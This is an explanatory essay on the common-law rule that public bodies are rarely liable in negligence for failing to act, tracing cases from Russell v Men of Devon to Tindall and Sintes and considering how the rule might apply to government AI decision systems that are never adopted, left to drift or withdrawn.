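# Why public bodies are rarely sued for failing to act, and whether that rule should govern government AI

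## What is the rule, and where did it come from?

The eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (1911) set out when a person in England could sue a public body for neglecting its work. A body that injured someone by carelessly carrying out a duty under an Act of Parliament had to pay damages. If the body did not carry out the duty at all, the remedy was "not by action but by indictment or mandamus". An indictment is a criminal charge and mandamus is a court order to do the work, and neither compensated the injured person.

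The plainest examples involve roads. The Law Reform Commission of Western Australia collected several in *Liability of Highway Authorities* (1978). A road authority that dug a hole in the road and did not fill it had to pay for the accident that followed, and so did one that left a heap of soil unlit after dark. But an authority that let traffic wear a pothole into the road owed nothing, even if it knew about the pothole.

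The encyclopedia added two qualifications. The rule was fully established only for road repair, and in other fields the courts looked hard for carelessness in what the body had done, so that the claim could go ahead. The general statement was therefore broader than the decisions behind it, and any argument for applying it to a new field has to account for that.

Government software is such a field. Public bodies now use computer systems to help decide who gets a benefit, whom to inspect and which children may be at risk. A body can do harm by running a system badly. It can also fail people by not adopting a system, or by neglecting or switching off one it already has, and under the old rule those people would have no claim for damages. Whether they should have a claim depends partly on why judges made the rule.

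### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim compensation. The most relevant tort here is negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take care (duty), that he took less care than a reasonable person would have (breach), and that this caused her (causation) harm of a kind the law compensates (damage). A defendant who owed no duty of care wins, however careless he was. Modern judges treat the old rule as a question of duty. In *Brodie v Singleton Shire Council* (2001), Chief Justice Gleeson of the High Court of Australia explained that the rule, though called an immunity, concerns how far a road authority's duty of care to road users extends.

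A statutory duty is something an Act says a public body must do, and a statutory power is something it may do. One section of the Public Health Act 1875 contained both. It provided that town authorities "shall" have their streets paved and repaired when necessary, and "may" put up fences and posts to protect pedestrians.

A person failed by a public body can try to sue under the relevant Act for breach of statutory duty, or can sue in negligence with the Act as background. The opening speech in the House of Lords decision *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004) contains a warning against confusing the two claims. For breach of statutory duty, the judge asks whether Parliament meant to create a private remedy, while in negligence the judge asks whether the Act excludes one.

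Misfeasance means carrying out a public duty or power carelessly, so that someone suffers harm. Nonfeasance means not carrying it out at all. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Litigation Notes* describe nonfeasance on the roads as a failure to do anything, "thus allowing deterioration to take its course". (Misfeasance in public office is a different tort, which requires an official to have abused power in bad faith.) An Australian judge whom the High Court of Australia cited could find no one who had applied the distinction to public authorities before Mr Justice Willes did in 1867, which was 79 years after the leading case.

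Mandamus, Latin for "we command", was a writ by which the Court of King's Bench ordered an official or a public body to do what the law already required. Disobedience was contempt of court. The judges could order a county to mend its bridge, but the writ did not compensate the owner of a waggon that the bridge had already damaged. English courts still make such orders, now called mandatory orders. For centuries, the usual way to take action against people who neglected a road was by indictment, a formal criminal charge.

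### The parish and its fine

At common law, the inhabitants of a parish had to repair its highways, and the inhabitants of a county had to repair the bridges outside its towns. The parish appointed a surveyor to oversee the work and paid for it through a rate, a local tax on the inhabitants.

The remedy for a decayed road was to prosecute the parish. Under the Tudor highway statutes, a single justice of the peace could start the prosecution, and his accusation had the same force as one from twelve jurors. If the prosecution succeeded, the inhabitants paid a fine to the Crown, and none of it went to a traveller who had broken a wheel on the road.

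The fine was meant to get the road mended. The fullest account of the practice is in *Charles W. Hill vs. City of Boston* (1877), in which Chief Justice Gray of Massachusetts reviewed four centuries of English authority before rejecting the claim of an eight-year-old boy who had fallen over a low stair rail at school. Gray quoted Chief Justice Holt, who told a parish in Queen Anne's reign that "the matter is not at an end by the defendants being fined". The court would keep issuing writs of distringas, which put pressure on defendants by seizing their property, until it heard that the road was in good repair. In a case about a neglected county bridge, Holt said the court could order the arrest of all the county's inhabitants and "catch as many as one can of them".

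Indictment had some force as a way of getting roads repaired. Prosecutors were still using it in 1888, when the Divisional Court decided *The Queen v. The Mayor, Aldermen, and Burgesses of Wakefield*, a case about an indictment for non-repair. But the procedure had no place for the injured person.

A law report from the 1460s gives the reason. If a common road is out of repair and my horse sinks in the mud, I cannot sue those who ought to have repaired it, because the matter is "popular", meaning that it belongs to the public, and the Crown must deal with it by prosecution. Later judges relied heavily on this passage, but Gray pointed out that it was weak authority. It records the opinion of a lawyer, Heydon, who seems to have been counsel and never a judge. It could also be read as stating only the ordinary principle that a nuisance to everybody is a matter for indictment and not for a private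 suit.

In the seventeenth century Chief Justice Vaughan offered a more practical explanation. Villages and counties were not corporations, he said, so there was nobody to sue, and a man hurt by a ruined bridge was like someone injured by a stranger he could not identify. Gray found this hard to follow, because the Crown could find the same inhabitants when it wanted to fine them.

Vaughan also thought that an injured traveller could sue if one particular person or corporation had to repair the road. On that view, claims failed because the defendant was the public at large, not because they concerned a failure to act. The House of Lords acted on the same view in 1834. The King had released the corporation of Lyme Regis from an old rent, and in return it had to maintain the town's sea defences. It let them decay, the sea damaged a Mr Henley's buildings, and the corporation had to pay him,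 although its only fault was neglect. For roads, Vaughan's exception may never have led to a successful claim. Lord Hoffmann said in *Gorringe* that nobody had ever been liable to a private claimant for failing to repair a highway, and a judge in 1862 knew of no successful claim against a landowner whose tenure obliged him to mend one.

### *Russell v Men of Devon* (1788)

The question came before the King's Bench when a county bridge in Devon fell out of repair and damaged a waggon. The waggon's owners sued "the men dwelling in the county of Devon". The defendants demurred, meaning they accepted the facts for the sake of argument but said the law gave the owners no claim against them. According to the Law Book Company of Australasia's *Local Bodies' Statutory Liabilities* (1908), they argued mainly that the men of Devon could not be sued as a body, because they were not a corporation and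 changed from day to day, and that no individual could sue over a road or bridge that the public ought to repair.

The judges agreed and dismissed the claim. They gave a cluster of reasons:

- No one had won such an action before, and no statute had created one.
- The county had no common fund. A successful claimant would have to take his damages from one or more unlucky inhabitants, and people who had moved to Devon after the accident would have to contribute.
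- Allowing the claim would lead to "an infinity of actions".
- The action was against the public, and Mr Justice Ashhurst thought it better for one person to "sustain an injury than that the public should suffer an inconvenience".

Lord Kenyon, the Chief Justice, gave most weight to the fact that the county was not a corporation. He accepted that a traveller could sue an individual who had a duty to repair, but said that if it was reasonable to make a county pay too, the claimants should go to Parliament. The decision did not depend on the difference between acting and not acting, or on any finding that the county had behaved reasonably. Some years later the same court held that the inhabitants of Devon could be indicted for the same sort of neglect, so they did have a duty, but they owed it to the Crown.

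Lord Kenyon's point about the corporation soon weakened, because an Act of 1803 allowed people to sue a county in the name of its surveyor. When an injured man tried this in the 1850s, two courts had to decide what *Russell* had meant. Chief Baron Pollock thought the only obstacle in 1788 had been that the inhabitants were not a corporation. The higher court thought the decision rested on wider grounds. Both courts still refused the claim, because the Act had changed the name of the defendant without adding to the county's obligations.

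By 1812, Massachusetts courts too treated *Russell* as a precedent that could stand without its original reasons. A traveller sued a town that was a corporation, had a treasury and had a statutory duty to maintain its roads, so his lawyer argued that none of the objections in *Russell* applied. The judges replied that the common law did not allow such a claim.

### The ship in the mud

Roads and bridges were free to use, or at least the parish made no profit from them. Victorian public bodies increasingly ran things they charged for, and in those cases judges held that those bodies could be liable.

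The ship *Sierra Nevada*, carrying guano, ran aground on a bank of mud while trying to enter the Wellington Dock at Liverpool. Water and mud got in and spoiled part of the cargo. The dock belonged to trustees, who were in effect the members of the town council. They collected tolls under Acts of Parliament and had to spend the money on the docks. The owners of the guano alleged that the trustees knew about the mud and had ample funds to clear it, but left it there.

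Gibbs and the other plaintiffs lost at first. In *Gibbs and Others v the Trustees of the Liverpool Docks*, decided in November 1856, the Court of Exchequer held that the trustees were not liable for the mud, even with the funds in hand, because they performed a public duty, made no personal gain and had discretion over when to spend money on repairs. An appeal court reversed that decision. The trustees then appealed to the House of Lords in *The Mersey Docks and Harbour Board Trustees v Gibbs and Others*. The Lords heard argument in three separate years and ruled against the trustees in June 1866.

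The Lords reasoned that a body that runs docks and takes tolls does on a large scale what a private dock owner would do. They concluded that, unless the Act says otherwise, Parliament must have meant such a body to be liable as a private owner would be, up to the limit of its corporate funds. Lord Cranworth, the Lord Chancellor, thought it would be strange if a shipowner could recover his loss in one port but not in the next because their management was set up differently. The Lords also held that the tolls had to meet the claim, although the trustees kept none of them for themselves, and that trustees who carelessly failed to discover a danger were as liable as trustees who knew of it.

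This seems to conflict with the rule, because the trustees did not put the mud there and only failed to remove it. The appeal court had treated the wrong as an act instead. It held that anyone who controlled a dock and took tolls for it had a duty "to forbear from keeping it open" once they knew that ships could not use it safely. The failure to maintain the dock became misfeasance because the trustees carelessly kept inviting ships in. They could have avoided liability by either dredging or closing the entrance.

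Lawyers disagreed about how broadly the decision applied. It came to stand for the broad rule that a public body that runs a service must pay for harm caused by running it carelessly. Gray, who had to consider a city's finances, limited it to new duties of a kind that trading companies ordinarily perform, which excluded schools and free roads.

### The hunt for carelessness

Court decisions between 1866 and 1892 also show what the encyclopedia meant by looking hard for carelessness. Canterbury's local board had stones broken for road mending and left them in an unlit heap on the highway at night. The judges made it pay for the carriage accident that followed, because anyone who obstructs a road is liable, even the road authority. At Hindley a pedestrian was hurt by a grating that had been dangerous for six months. The pedestrian won what looks like a case of simple non-repair, because the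 board owned the sewer beneath and the court treated the grating as part of it.

The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, went further in 1879. The town of Bathurst in New South Wales had built a brick drain in a street and let it fall into disrepair, so that a hole opened. The judges said that because the town had built the drain, it had to keep the drain from becoming a danger, or at least fence the hole or fill it in.

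Some of the distinctions that followed are hard to defend. According to the Law Book Company of Australasia, a road surface at Worthing wore away until a valve cover stuck out and caused an accident. The local board had to pay because it was responsible for both the waterworks and the road. When the road around a fire-plug in Lambeth wore down in the same way, the defendant was not liable because it was a water company with no responsibility for the road. An injured person's chance of compensation therefore depended on how Parliament had divided functions among local bodies.

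Claims about a pure failure to provide something rarely succeeded, even when they didn't involve roads. In 1877 a timber merchant sued the Newcastle water company because its fire-plugs had no pressure when his yard burned down. The company had breached its Act, which set a penalty of £10. Lord Cairns held that the company was liable only for the penalty, because otherwise it would become the unpaid insurer of every house in the district. He relied on the terms of the Act and the size of the potential liability, not on anything specific to parishes.

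### *Cowley v Newmarket* (1892)

By this time elected boards had replaced the parish surveyor in the towns. The Public Health Act 1875 gave them control of the streets and required them to carry out repairs. They were corporations and they raised rates, so Lord Kenyon's objections no longer applied.

William Cowley was walking along a highway at Newmarket when he fell down a sudden drop. The owner of the adjoining land had made the drop while building an approach to his property without the local board's permission, and the board had left it there. Cowley sued the board and lost in the House of Lords in *Cowley v The Newmarket Local Board* (1892). Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, cited the case of the horse in the mire and said that local bodies had not been liable for nonfeasance (failing to act) on the roads for more than a century. Lord Hannen followed his own 1870 judgment, given when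 he was a junior judge. Quoting an earlier case, he said Parliament had moved the parish's duty to new bodies "simply in order to provide machinery" for performing it. A claimant had to show that Parliament clearly intended to create a new liability, and an instruction to repair was not enough by itself.

A much later case, the Gibraltar Court of Appeal's *Almeda and Edery v. Attorney-General* (2001), gives the clearest explanation of what remained of the old reasoning. Sir Iain Glidewell observed that the boards had money to pay damages, so the lack of a fund could no longer be the reason for protecting them. The remaining reason was the legal theory that the inhabitants of the parish still had the duty to repair, and that the board shared their protection because it merely acted for them. In practice the board did everything. Glidewell accepted that the gap between theory and practice widened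 over the years, but the theory held until Parliament took the duty away from the inhabitants in 1960.

The fear of endless litigation did not lapse in the same way, because it was a prediction and English courts had never put it to the test on the roads. There was some evidence against it. Massachusetts had made its towns pay for road defects by statute since the seventeenth century, and the Liverpool trustees had been exposed to every shipowner using the port since 1866. (Parliament finally abolished the road immunity in an Act of 1961.)

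Ashhurst's preference for the public over the individual also survived, and it has proved the most durable of the reasons because it does not depend on who mends the roads. Later judges turned it into an argument about budgets. A road authority with limited money must choose which roads to mend. Chief Justice Gleeson wrote in the High Court of Australia that people usually regard such choices as a matter for political accountability and not for the courts. The argument is serious, but *Russell* was hardly decided on it, and it does not explain why the law should treat a dock authority, which also has a budget to manage, differently.

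The rule also spread to places that never had the conditions that produced it. Western Australia had no parishes with a duty to repair roads, but the rule still protected its road authorities. In Gibraltar, Mrs Edery caught her foot in a pothole in 1994, and Mrs Almeda, aged 70, broke both wrists on broken paving in 1999. On the day set for the trial of Mrs Edery's claim, the government applied to add the old immunity to its defence. Glidewell could find no body of inhabitants in Gibraltar that had ever had a duty to mend the streets, and he would have let both women sue. His colleagues outvoted him, but the court urged the legislature to reconsider the immunity, which it called a relic of the past.

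### Four situations for government AI

In this report, an AI decision system is software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions about people for a public body. It may follow rules someone wrote or patterns it has learned from data. The old cases suggest four situations in which a person might complain about such a system.

- A public body runs a system and it does harm, for instance by stopping the benefits of someone who is entitled to them. The nearest old case is the heap of stones at Canterbury: the body has acted, and the argument will be about care, cause and loss.
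- A public body never adopts a system that would have helped. A hospital service declines to buy software that would have picked out a patient who was about to collapse. The old law had a ready answer to this. In 1936 the Australian judge Sir Owen Dixon wrote that a road authority incurred no liability by failing to build a road in the first place.
- A public body adopts a system and then leaves it unmaintained. The world changes, nobody updates the software, and its accuracy falls, which engineers call drift. Dixon's view was that an authority which let its road fall into disrepair was no more liable than one which never built it. But if officials go on using the system, it also resembles the Wellington Dock, open for business with mud across the entrance.
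- A public body withdraws a system on which people had come to depend. Switching something off is an act, although the person harmed may be no worse off than if the system had never existed. Among the examples that the Law Reform Commission of Western Australia gathered is an authority that cut down all but one of a line of trees marking the edge of a road. Drivers could no longer tell where the road ended, the remaining tree became a trap, and the authority was liable for misfeasance.

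## What counts today as failing to act?

English judges have largely stopped using the words misfeasance and nonfeasance in negligence cases. They now ask whether the defendant made matters worse for the claimant or only failed to confer a benefit on her. A defendant makes matters worse if he leaves her worse off than if he had never begun the activity, and he normally owes her a duty of care if he could have foreseen her injury. He fails to confer a benefit if he does not help her or protect her from a danger he did not create, and he then normally owes her no duty. An English court would start from the same question if someone sued in negligence over a government AI system.

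The new terms sort cases differently from the old ones. On the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s account, a public body was liable for doing its duty carelessly but not for doing nothing. Today a public body can do a job very badly and still count as having only failed to confer a benefit, while a driver who merely forgot something can count as having made matters worse.

### The sea wall

In the leading modern judgment, *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), Lords Leggatt and Burrows began their account of the earlier cases with *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941). A very high tide had broken a sea wall in Suffolk. The local catchment board had a statutory power to repair the wall but no duty to do so, and it worked so inefficiently that the land stayed under water for 178 days. The trial judge found that reasonable skill would have closed the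 gap in 14 days, and he held the board liable for the extra flooding. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords reversed the decision by four votes to one.

The landowners lost even though the board had started the work and done it carelessly, which is not the result the encyclopedia would lead a reader to expect. Viscount Simon said the board would have had to pay if its unskilful work had flooded more land, or had kept the water there longer than if the board had never come. It had done neither, and the landowners' real complaint was that the board had not helped them quickly enough. Lord Atkin dissented. He thought the board had taken on a duty to finish with reasonable speed by going onto the land and starting work.

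### *Anns* and the retreat from it

For a time in the 1970s and 1980s, English law moved towards Lord Atkin's view. In 1970, cracks opened in the walls of a block of flats in Wimbledon and the floors began to slope. The council had approved plans for foundations at least three feet deep, but the builders had gone down only two feet six inches. The council had the power to inspect the foundations before the builders covered them. Nobody had yet established whether its inspector had inspected them carelessly or not at all, and the leaseholders sued on both grounds.

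In *Anns and others v Merton London Borough Council*, reported in the Estates Gazette, Lord Wilberforce proposed a test for every negligence case. A judge should first ask whether the parties were close enough for the defendant to foresee that carelessness might harm the claimant. If so, a duty of care arose unless the judge found some reason to deny or limit it. For public bodies, Lord Wilberforce added a distinction between policy and operations. How many inspectors to employ was a question of policy, and the remedy for a council's wrong decision lay with voters. How carefully an inspector did his work was closer to operations, where a duty of care arose more easily. He cited an American case for the principle that an authority may decide whether to provide a lighthouse, but if it does, it must take care to keep the light working.

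The council argued that since it did not have to inspect at all, it could not be liable for inspecting badly. Lord Wilberforce called this "too crude an argument", because a council must at least give proper thought to whether to inspect. The majority in *East Suffolk* had limited the duty to avoiding extra damage, but he refused to apply that limit and explained the case as one about the board's discretion. Lord Salmon was more cautious, and thought the leaseholders would lose if the council had not inspected.

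Forty years later, in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*, Lord Reed (2018) explained what had gone wrong with Lord Wilberforce's test. Public bodies have many functions meant to protect people, and anyone can foresee that people will suffer if a body neglects those functions. Public bodies therefore met the first part of the test almost automatically, and only judges' views of public policy could spare them liability. The courts struggled to contain the claims that followed. In 1990 the House of Lords overruled *Anns* and, in *Caparo v Dickman*, stopped looking for a single test. Judges were to follow the settled categories of duty and extend them step by step, by analogy.

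### Powers that create no duty

After *Anns*, a narrower question remained about whether a public body should be liable to the people it was meant to protect if it leaves a power unused without good reason. One might think so, because Parliament gives public bodies their powers for a purpose.

The House of Lords considered this in *Stovin v Wise* (1996), which the barrister Paul Magrath (1996) reported in *Council not liable over dangerous junction*. A car turning out of Cemetery Lane in Wymondham, Norfolk, hit Mr Stovin's motorcycle and seriously injured him. A bank of earth blocked the view at the junction, and the council knew of three earlier accidents there. Eleven months before the crash, it had decided to act and asked British Rail, which owned the land, for permission to remove part of the bank. After a site meeting, nothing more happened. The trial judge put 30 per cent of the blame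 on the council.

The Lords held by three to two that the council owed road users no duty of care. Lord Hoffmann, for the majority, set two minimum conditions for basing a duty of care on a statutory power, "if it could be done at all". First, failing to use the power must have been irrational, so that the body in effect had a public law duty to act. Second, there must be exceptional grounds for thinking that the policy of the Act required compensation for people who suffered because the body did nothing. The case met neither condition. The council had discretion over whether to improve the junction, and drivers had to take the roads as they found them. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that the council's powers gave it a general responsibility for road safety, which could in the right circumstances become a duty to an individual.

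Lord Hoffmann had left slight room for claims over a failure to act. Eight years later, in *Gorringe v Calderdale*, he came close to ruling them out. Mrs Gorringe had driven fast towards a sharp crest on a Yorkshire road, seen a bus, braked and skidded into it. She suffered severe brain injuries. The council had once painted the word "SLOW" on the road before the crest, but the marking had disappeared, probably when workmen mended the surface seven or eight years earlier. The trial judge held the council entirely to blame, but the House of Lords unanimously held that it had owed her no duty.

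Lord Hoffmann now found it "difficult to imagine" a case in which a duty of care could rest simply on a public body's failure to provide a benefit, however irrational that failure was. He said his earlier speculation about such cases may have been ill-advised. He drew on the example of a homeless person whom a council wrongly fails to house. The courts had already decided that the Housing Act gave that person no right to damages, because Parliament had paid for housing in the general public interest and had not promised cash to anyone who missed out. He thought it would be absurd if the common law supplied the damages that the Act withheld. A claimant who can point only to a power, and not to a duty, has an even weaker case.

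He also worried about cost. Mrs Gorringe's trial had lasted six days, with council officers testifying and a long dispute over documents, and he predicted that such inquiries would consume much of the road safety budget. He based this prediction largely on that one trial, but the argument from the Act does not depend on it.

The council had once painted the sign, but Lord Rodger said that when the paint disappeared, the road went back to what it had been before the council used its power, and the council had no duty to use that power again. Lord Hoffmann accepted one limit, which was that if a road authority leads careful drivers to expect something about the state of the road, it must not let that expectation become a trap. In 1979 the Court of Appeal had held a council liable on roughly that ground, after it removed the white lines at a junction and did not repaint them. Lord Hoffmann declined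 to say whether that decision was right.

### The same rules as for anyone else

Two police cases completed the change. In the UK Supreme Court case *Michael and others v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang 999 at 2.29 in the morning. Her former boyfriend had found her with another man, bitten her ear and said he would come back to kill her. Officers should have reached her within about five minutes. Instead, according to *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales*, by the barristers' chambers 12KBW, the call was graded as allowing them an hour. About a quarter of an hour later she rang again and screamed. The police arrived to find that he had stabbed her to death.

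Five of the seven justices held that the police had owed her no duty of care. A third party had killed her, and the common law does not generally make anyone pay for failing to prevent harm caused by someone else. Lord Toulson, for the majority, said that when the state sets up a protective system at public expense and it fails, it does not follow that the public should also pay to compensate the victim. Mr Justice Ashhurst had put the public's interest before the individual's on similar grounds in 1788.

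*Robinson* was decided the other way. Police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a shopping street in Huddersfield as Mrs Robinson, aged 76, walked past within a yard of him. The men struggled, knocked her down and fell on top of her. The trial judge found the officers careless because one of the two who planned the arrest had not noticed her, they could have waited for a safer moment, and two of the four stood too far away to help at once. But he thought the police were immune. The Court of Appeal held that they owed no duty, because it would not be "fair, just and reasonable" to impose one on officers doing their core work, and because the suspect, not the officers, had caused the harm.

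The Supreme Court allowed Mrs Robinson's appeal. The arrest itself had created the risk to her, so this was not a failure to protect. Reed said that judges should reserve the question of what is fair, just and reasonable for new types of case, and that the duty not to injure a passer-by through one's own carelessness was long settled.

Equal treatment therefore both exposes public bodies to liability and protects them from it. A police force has to pay for carelessly knocking someone over, as a private security firm would, but not for failing to rescue someone, because a bystander wouldn't have to either. The comparison with the bystander is the weaker of the two, because a bystander lacks the training, budget and statutory job of protecting people on which Lord Wilberforce and Lord Nicholls relied. The modern answer is that Parliament can attach a right to damages to a public function when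 it wants to, and that where it has not, the function alone gives the victim no claim.

### Black ice on the A413

At about half past four on the morning of 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall's car slid on black ice and rolled into a ditch beside the A413. He had worked as a road gritter for ten years and knew the ice was dangerous to other drivers. He waved at passing traffic to stop or slow down, then rang the police, who arrived at 5.03. The officers put out a "police slow" sign, swept debris off the road and asked for a gritter without saying that it was urgent. An ambulance took Mr Kendall away. At 5.26 the officers left and took the sign with them. About twenty minutes later, another driver lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died.

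The officers faced disciplinary proceedings, but Mr Tindall's widow also sued the chief constable for damages. The chief constable applied to strike out her claim. A judge hearing such an application assumes that the claimant can prove everything she alleges and asks whether the law would then give her a remedy. The High Court let the claim go to trial, but the Court of Appeal struck it out. In October 2024, five Supreme Court justices unanimously dismissed Mrs Tindall's appeal.

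Leggatt and Burrows called the officers' conduct a serious dereliction of the duty they owed to society at large, but that did not give Mrs Tindall a claim. The officers had not caused the ice, so she had to show either that they had made matters worse or that an exception to the general rule applied, such as a promise to protect her husband. She failed to establish an exception, and most of the argument was about whether the officers had made matters worse.

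Her lawyers pointed out that Mr Kendall would have gone on waving at cars if the police had never come. He stopped when they arrived because he naturally assumed they would deal with the ice, but they left without doing so. The court accepted that this kind of interference can create a duty of care, which no English court had clearly held before. A defendant who knows, or ought to know, that someone needs help and that he has discouraged or prevented another person from giving it must take reasonable steps to help. On this principle, the Suffolk landowners might have won if they had been about to hire their own contractor and the board had known that its arrival would discourage them from doing so.

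Mrs Tindall's claim failed because the police had no reason to know what Mr Kendall had been doing. He told the call handler that cars were driving past without stopping, but he seemed to be asking for help for himself. To the officers he was "a victim, not a rescuer". Her lawyers hoped that better evidence might emerge at a trial, but the judges thought this fanciful after ten years and several investigations. They added that the law was no longer in flux, so courts could dismiss claims like hers without a trial.

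*Tindall* also corrected an earlier decision about a party of canoeists in trouble at sea. The coastguard had sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area, and four children died of hypothermia. In 1997 a judge struck out the claim because he thought it nonsensical to hold the coastguard liable for misdirecting the Navy's helicopter when it would not be liable for misdirecting its own. Leggatt and Burrows held that he was wrong, because the Navy was a separate legal person and an outside rescuer like any other. They may be right in principle, but the 1997 judge's discomfort is understandable, because a victim's claim can again depend on how the state has divided up its functions, as it did over the valve cover at Worthing and the fire-plug in Lambeth.

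An academic case note, *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, criticises the judgment for a different reason, which is that it leaves unclear whether the police made matters worse without being able to foresee it, or did not make matters worse at all. The court accepted that their arrival caused Mr Kendall to stop, which suggests that they did make matters worse. But it also adopted a definition of interference that includes what the defendant knew or ought to have known, which suggests that there was no interference without such knowledge. The result in *Tindall* is the same on either reading. In later cases, however, a judge who does not separate the question of foreseeability from the question of whether a body made matters worse might decide that it did simply because the harm was easy to foresee. In *Michael*, the police had not made matters worse even though the harm was very easy to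 foresee.

### Worse than what?

To decide whether the police made matters worse, a judge needs a baseline against which to compare the claimant's position. The legal scholar Sandy Steel had pointed out that it is hard to say what the baseline should be, and the court acknowledged this difficulty when it summed up the law in paragraph 44 of *Tindall*.

Whether the officers made the A413 more dangerous by leaving depends on the comparison used. At 5.25 drivers had a sign and flashing blue lights to warn them, and at 5.27 they had neither. Compared with 5.25, the officers made the road more dangerous. One could also compare Mr Tindall's position with that of a driver whom competent officers had protected, but then every careless failure to help would count as harm, and the distinction between the two would disappear. Leggatt and Burrows instead asked how he would have fared without any police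 involvement, so that the whole activity had never begun. On that comparison the officers did not make the road more dangerous, because they took away only the warnings they had brought. Help that is inadequate from the start, or that the helper does not keep up, therefore creates no duty.

The court derived this baseline from the general rule. Nobody has to begin an activity that might benefit someone else, so a person who ends up where she would have been without it has lost nothing she had a right to. The reasoning is consistent, but it depends on the rule, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a police force, unlike a passer-by, should have to begin such an activity.

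The baseline handles well a puzzle that troubled earlier lawyers. A driver parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, and the car rolls into another vehicle. His only fault was an omission, yet everyone agrees that he should pay. The court solved this by looking at the whole activity of driving. If he had not driven there, the car would not have rolled, so he made matters worse.

The Court of Appeal considered three harder cases together in *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997). In Hampshire, the fire brigade turned off the sprinklers in a burning building, and the fire spread and destroyed it. In London, some small fires on waste land were already out when the brigade arrived, and the crew left without checking the premises next door, where a fire later broke out. In West Yorkshire, a chapel burned down because some hydrants near it did not work and the crew found others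 too late. Only the Hampshire brigade had to pay. If the brigades had never come, the Hampshire building would still have had its sprinklers, but the London premises and the chapel would have been no better off.

The Hampshire brigade could have escaped liability by showing that the building would have burned down even if no one had come and the sprinklers had stayed on, but it was unable to do so. The burden of proof was on the brigade, which matters a good deal when nobody can be sure what would have happened.

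The Court of Appeal also defended the lenient treatment of the other two brigades. A brigade owes no common law duty to answer a call, and it is not liable if its crew gets lost on the way or drives into a tree. It would be odd to hold a crew liable for fighting a fire badly when it would not be liable for never arriving. The judges gave the example of a rescuer who has no duty to save a drowning man but tries and bungles it. It would be strange to make the rescuer pay the man's family when the man would have drowned anyway.

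It is still difficult to decide how much to include in "the activity". If the activity on the A413 was putting out a sign and taking it away again, nobody was worse off for it. If it was the whole police attendance, Mr Kendall's abandoned warnings count as well. The court took the wider view both there and in the handbrake example, but it gave no general method for deciding where an activity begins and ends. Deciding that is manageable for a 23-minute visit, but it will be harder for a service that has run for years, when hardly anyone can say what people would have done without it.

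### Decisions since *Tindall*

The Court of Appeal has applied the test strictly. *Duty of care owed by public bodies considered by the Court of Appeal*, by the solicitors Nichola Johnston and Rebecca Maby, describes two police cases that the court decided together in January 2025. In one, police knew that a man had been stalking Ms Woodcock and had threatened to kill her. A neighbour rang to say that he was loitering outside her house, and the call handler said that officers would "go straight round", but nobody warned Ms Woodcock. She went outside and he stabbed her repeatedly. The court held that the police owed her no duty. There was no evidence that the neighbour would have protected Ms Woodcock if the call handler had not said this, or that the police could have foreseen that the call handler's words would stop the neighbour from protecting her.

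In the other case, an officer in Wiltshire closed an investigation into indecent images of children because he wanted his inbox to make him and his team look good. He later received a report suggesting that a particular man had downloaded the images, and did nothing. The man found work as a childminder and went on to commit 40 serious sexual offences. The trial judge found that effective police work would have prevented the abuse of the claimants. The fault and its connection with the harm were both plain, but the negligence claim still failed because the officer had not left the children worse off than if there had been no investigation.

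The Court of Appeal's *Sintes v LB Tower Hamlets* (2026), decided in June, applied the test beyond the emergency services. Eva Cobija Sintes broke her ankle when she tripped over metal poles that an unidentified trader had left in Whitechapel Market. The council licensed the traders, and its written procedures required officers to inspect the market at set times. The trial judge relied heavily on those procedures in finding for Sintes. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because the trader could have left the poles there even if the council had done nothing at all. The barrister Mark Erridge (2026), in *Public Authorities, Omissions and the Limits of Liability*, expects the decision to matter to many public bodies that inspect and license others, because such powers will rarely be enough to create a duty.

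The court gave the procedures no weight. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Cobija Sintes v Tower Hamlets*, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith said that *East Suffolk* would have been decided the same way with or without a flood manual. A public body therefore does not create a duty of care merely by writing itself demanding instructions. This protects bodies that write careful procedures, but someone hurt because officials ignored their own manual cannot rely on the manual alone.

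## When must a public body act to protect someone?

A public body that has not made matters worse may still owe someone a duty of care, because the rule against liability for failing to help has exceptions. English judges usually start from a list of exceptions that two legal scholars, Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel, published in 2016. Under this list, a defendant who did not create a danger must still take care to protect a person from it if he has assumed responsibility for protecting her, has prevented someone else from protecting her, has a special level of control over the danger, or has a status that obliges him to protect her. In *Tindall*, Leggatt and Burrows called the list a useful starting point but warned against reading it like a statute.

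The list does not include duties set by statute, although many public bodies work under Acts that order them to protect people. Someone they fail to protect might expect to be able to sue under the Act itself.

### Suing on the Act

The House of Lords considered such a claim in *X v Bedfordshire* (1995). Five children sued their county council for not using its child protection powers and duties to save them from harm by their parents. In a claim for breach of statutory duty, a judge reads the Act to decide whether Parliament imposed the duty to protect a limited class of people and meant to let them sue. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that the child protection Acts gave the children no right to sue on this basis.

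The wording of welfare legislation helps explain why these claims rarely succeed. The Children Act 1989 gives councils a "general duty" to safeguard children in need by providing a suitable range of services, and the courts have held that this does not oblige a council to meet the needs of any particular child. A council that suspects a child is suffering significant harm must make the enquiries it considers necessary. The health minister's duty to provide ambulances also extended only as far as the minister thought necessary. In *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors*, Lord Woolf (2000) described it as a target duty that gave nobody a right to damages. When an Act lets a body decide how much to do, it is hard to argue that Parliament promised any one person a fixed amount of help.

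The children also sued in negligence, and Lord Browne-Wilkinson rejected that claim on public policy grounds. He said that child protection involves several agencies and delicate decisions, and that the threat of litigation might make councils defensive. Later judges gave these arguments little weight. In *Poole Borough Council v GN*, Lord Reed (2019) held that policy no longer rules out a duty of care to children with whom social workers deal. But he did not treat the Act as creating one. He followed *Gorringe*, in which Lord Hoffmann had refused to allow damages in negligence that an Act withheld. That refusal is persuasive where Parliament considered whether to allow damages, but less so where the Act is silent and perhaps nobody thought about them.

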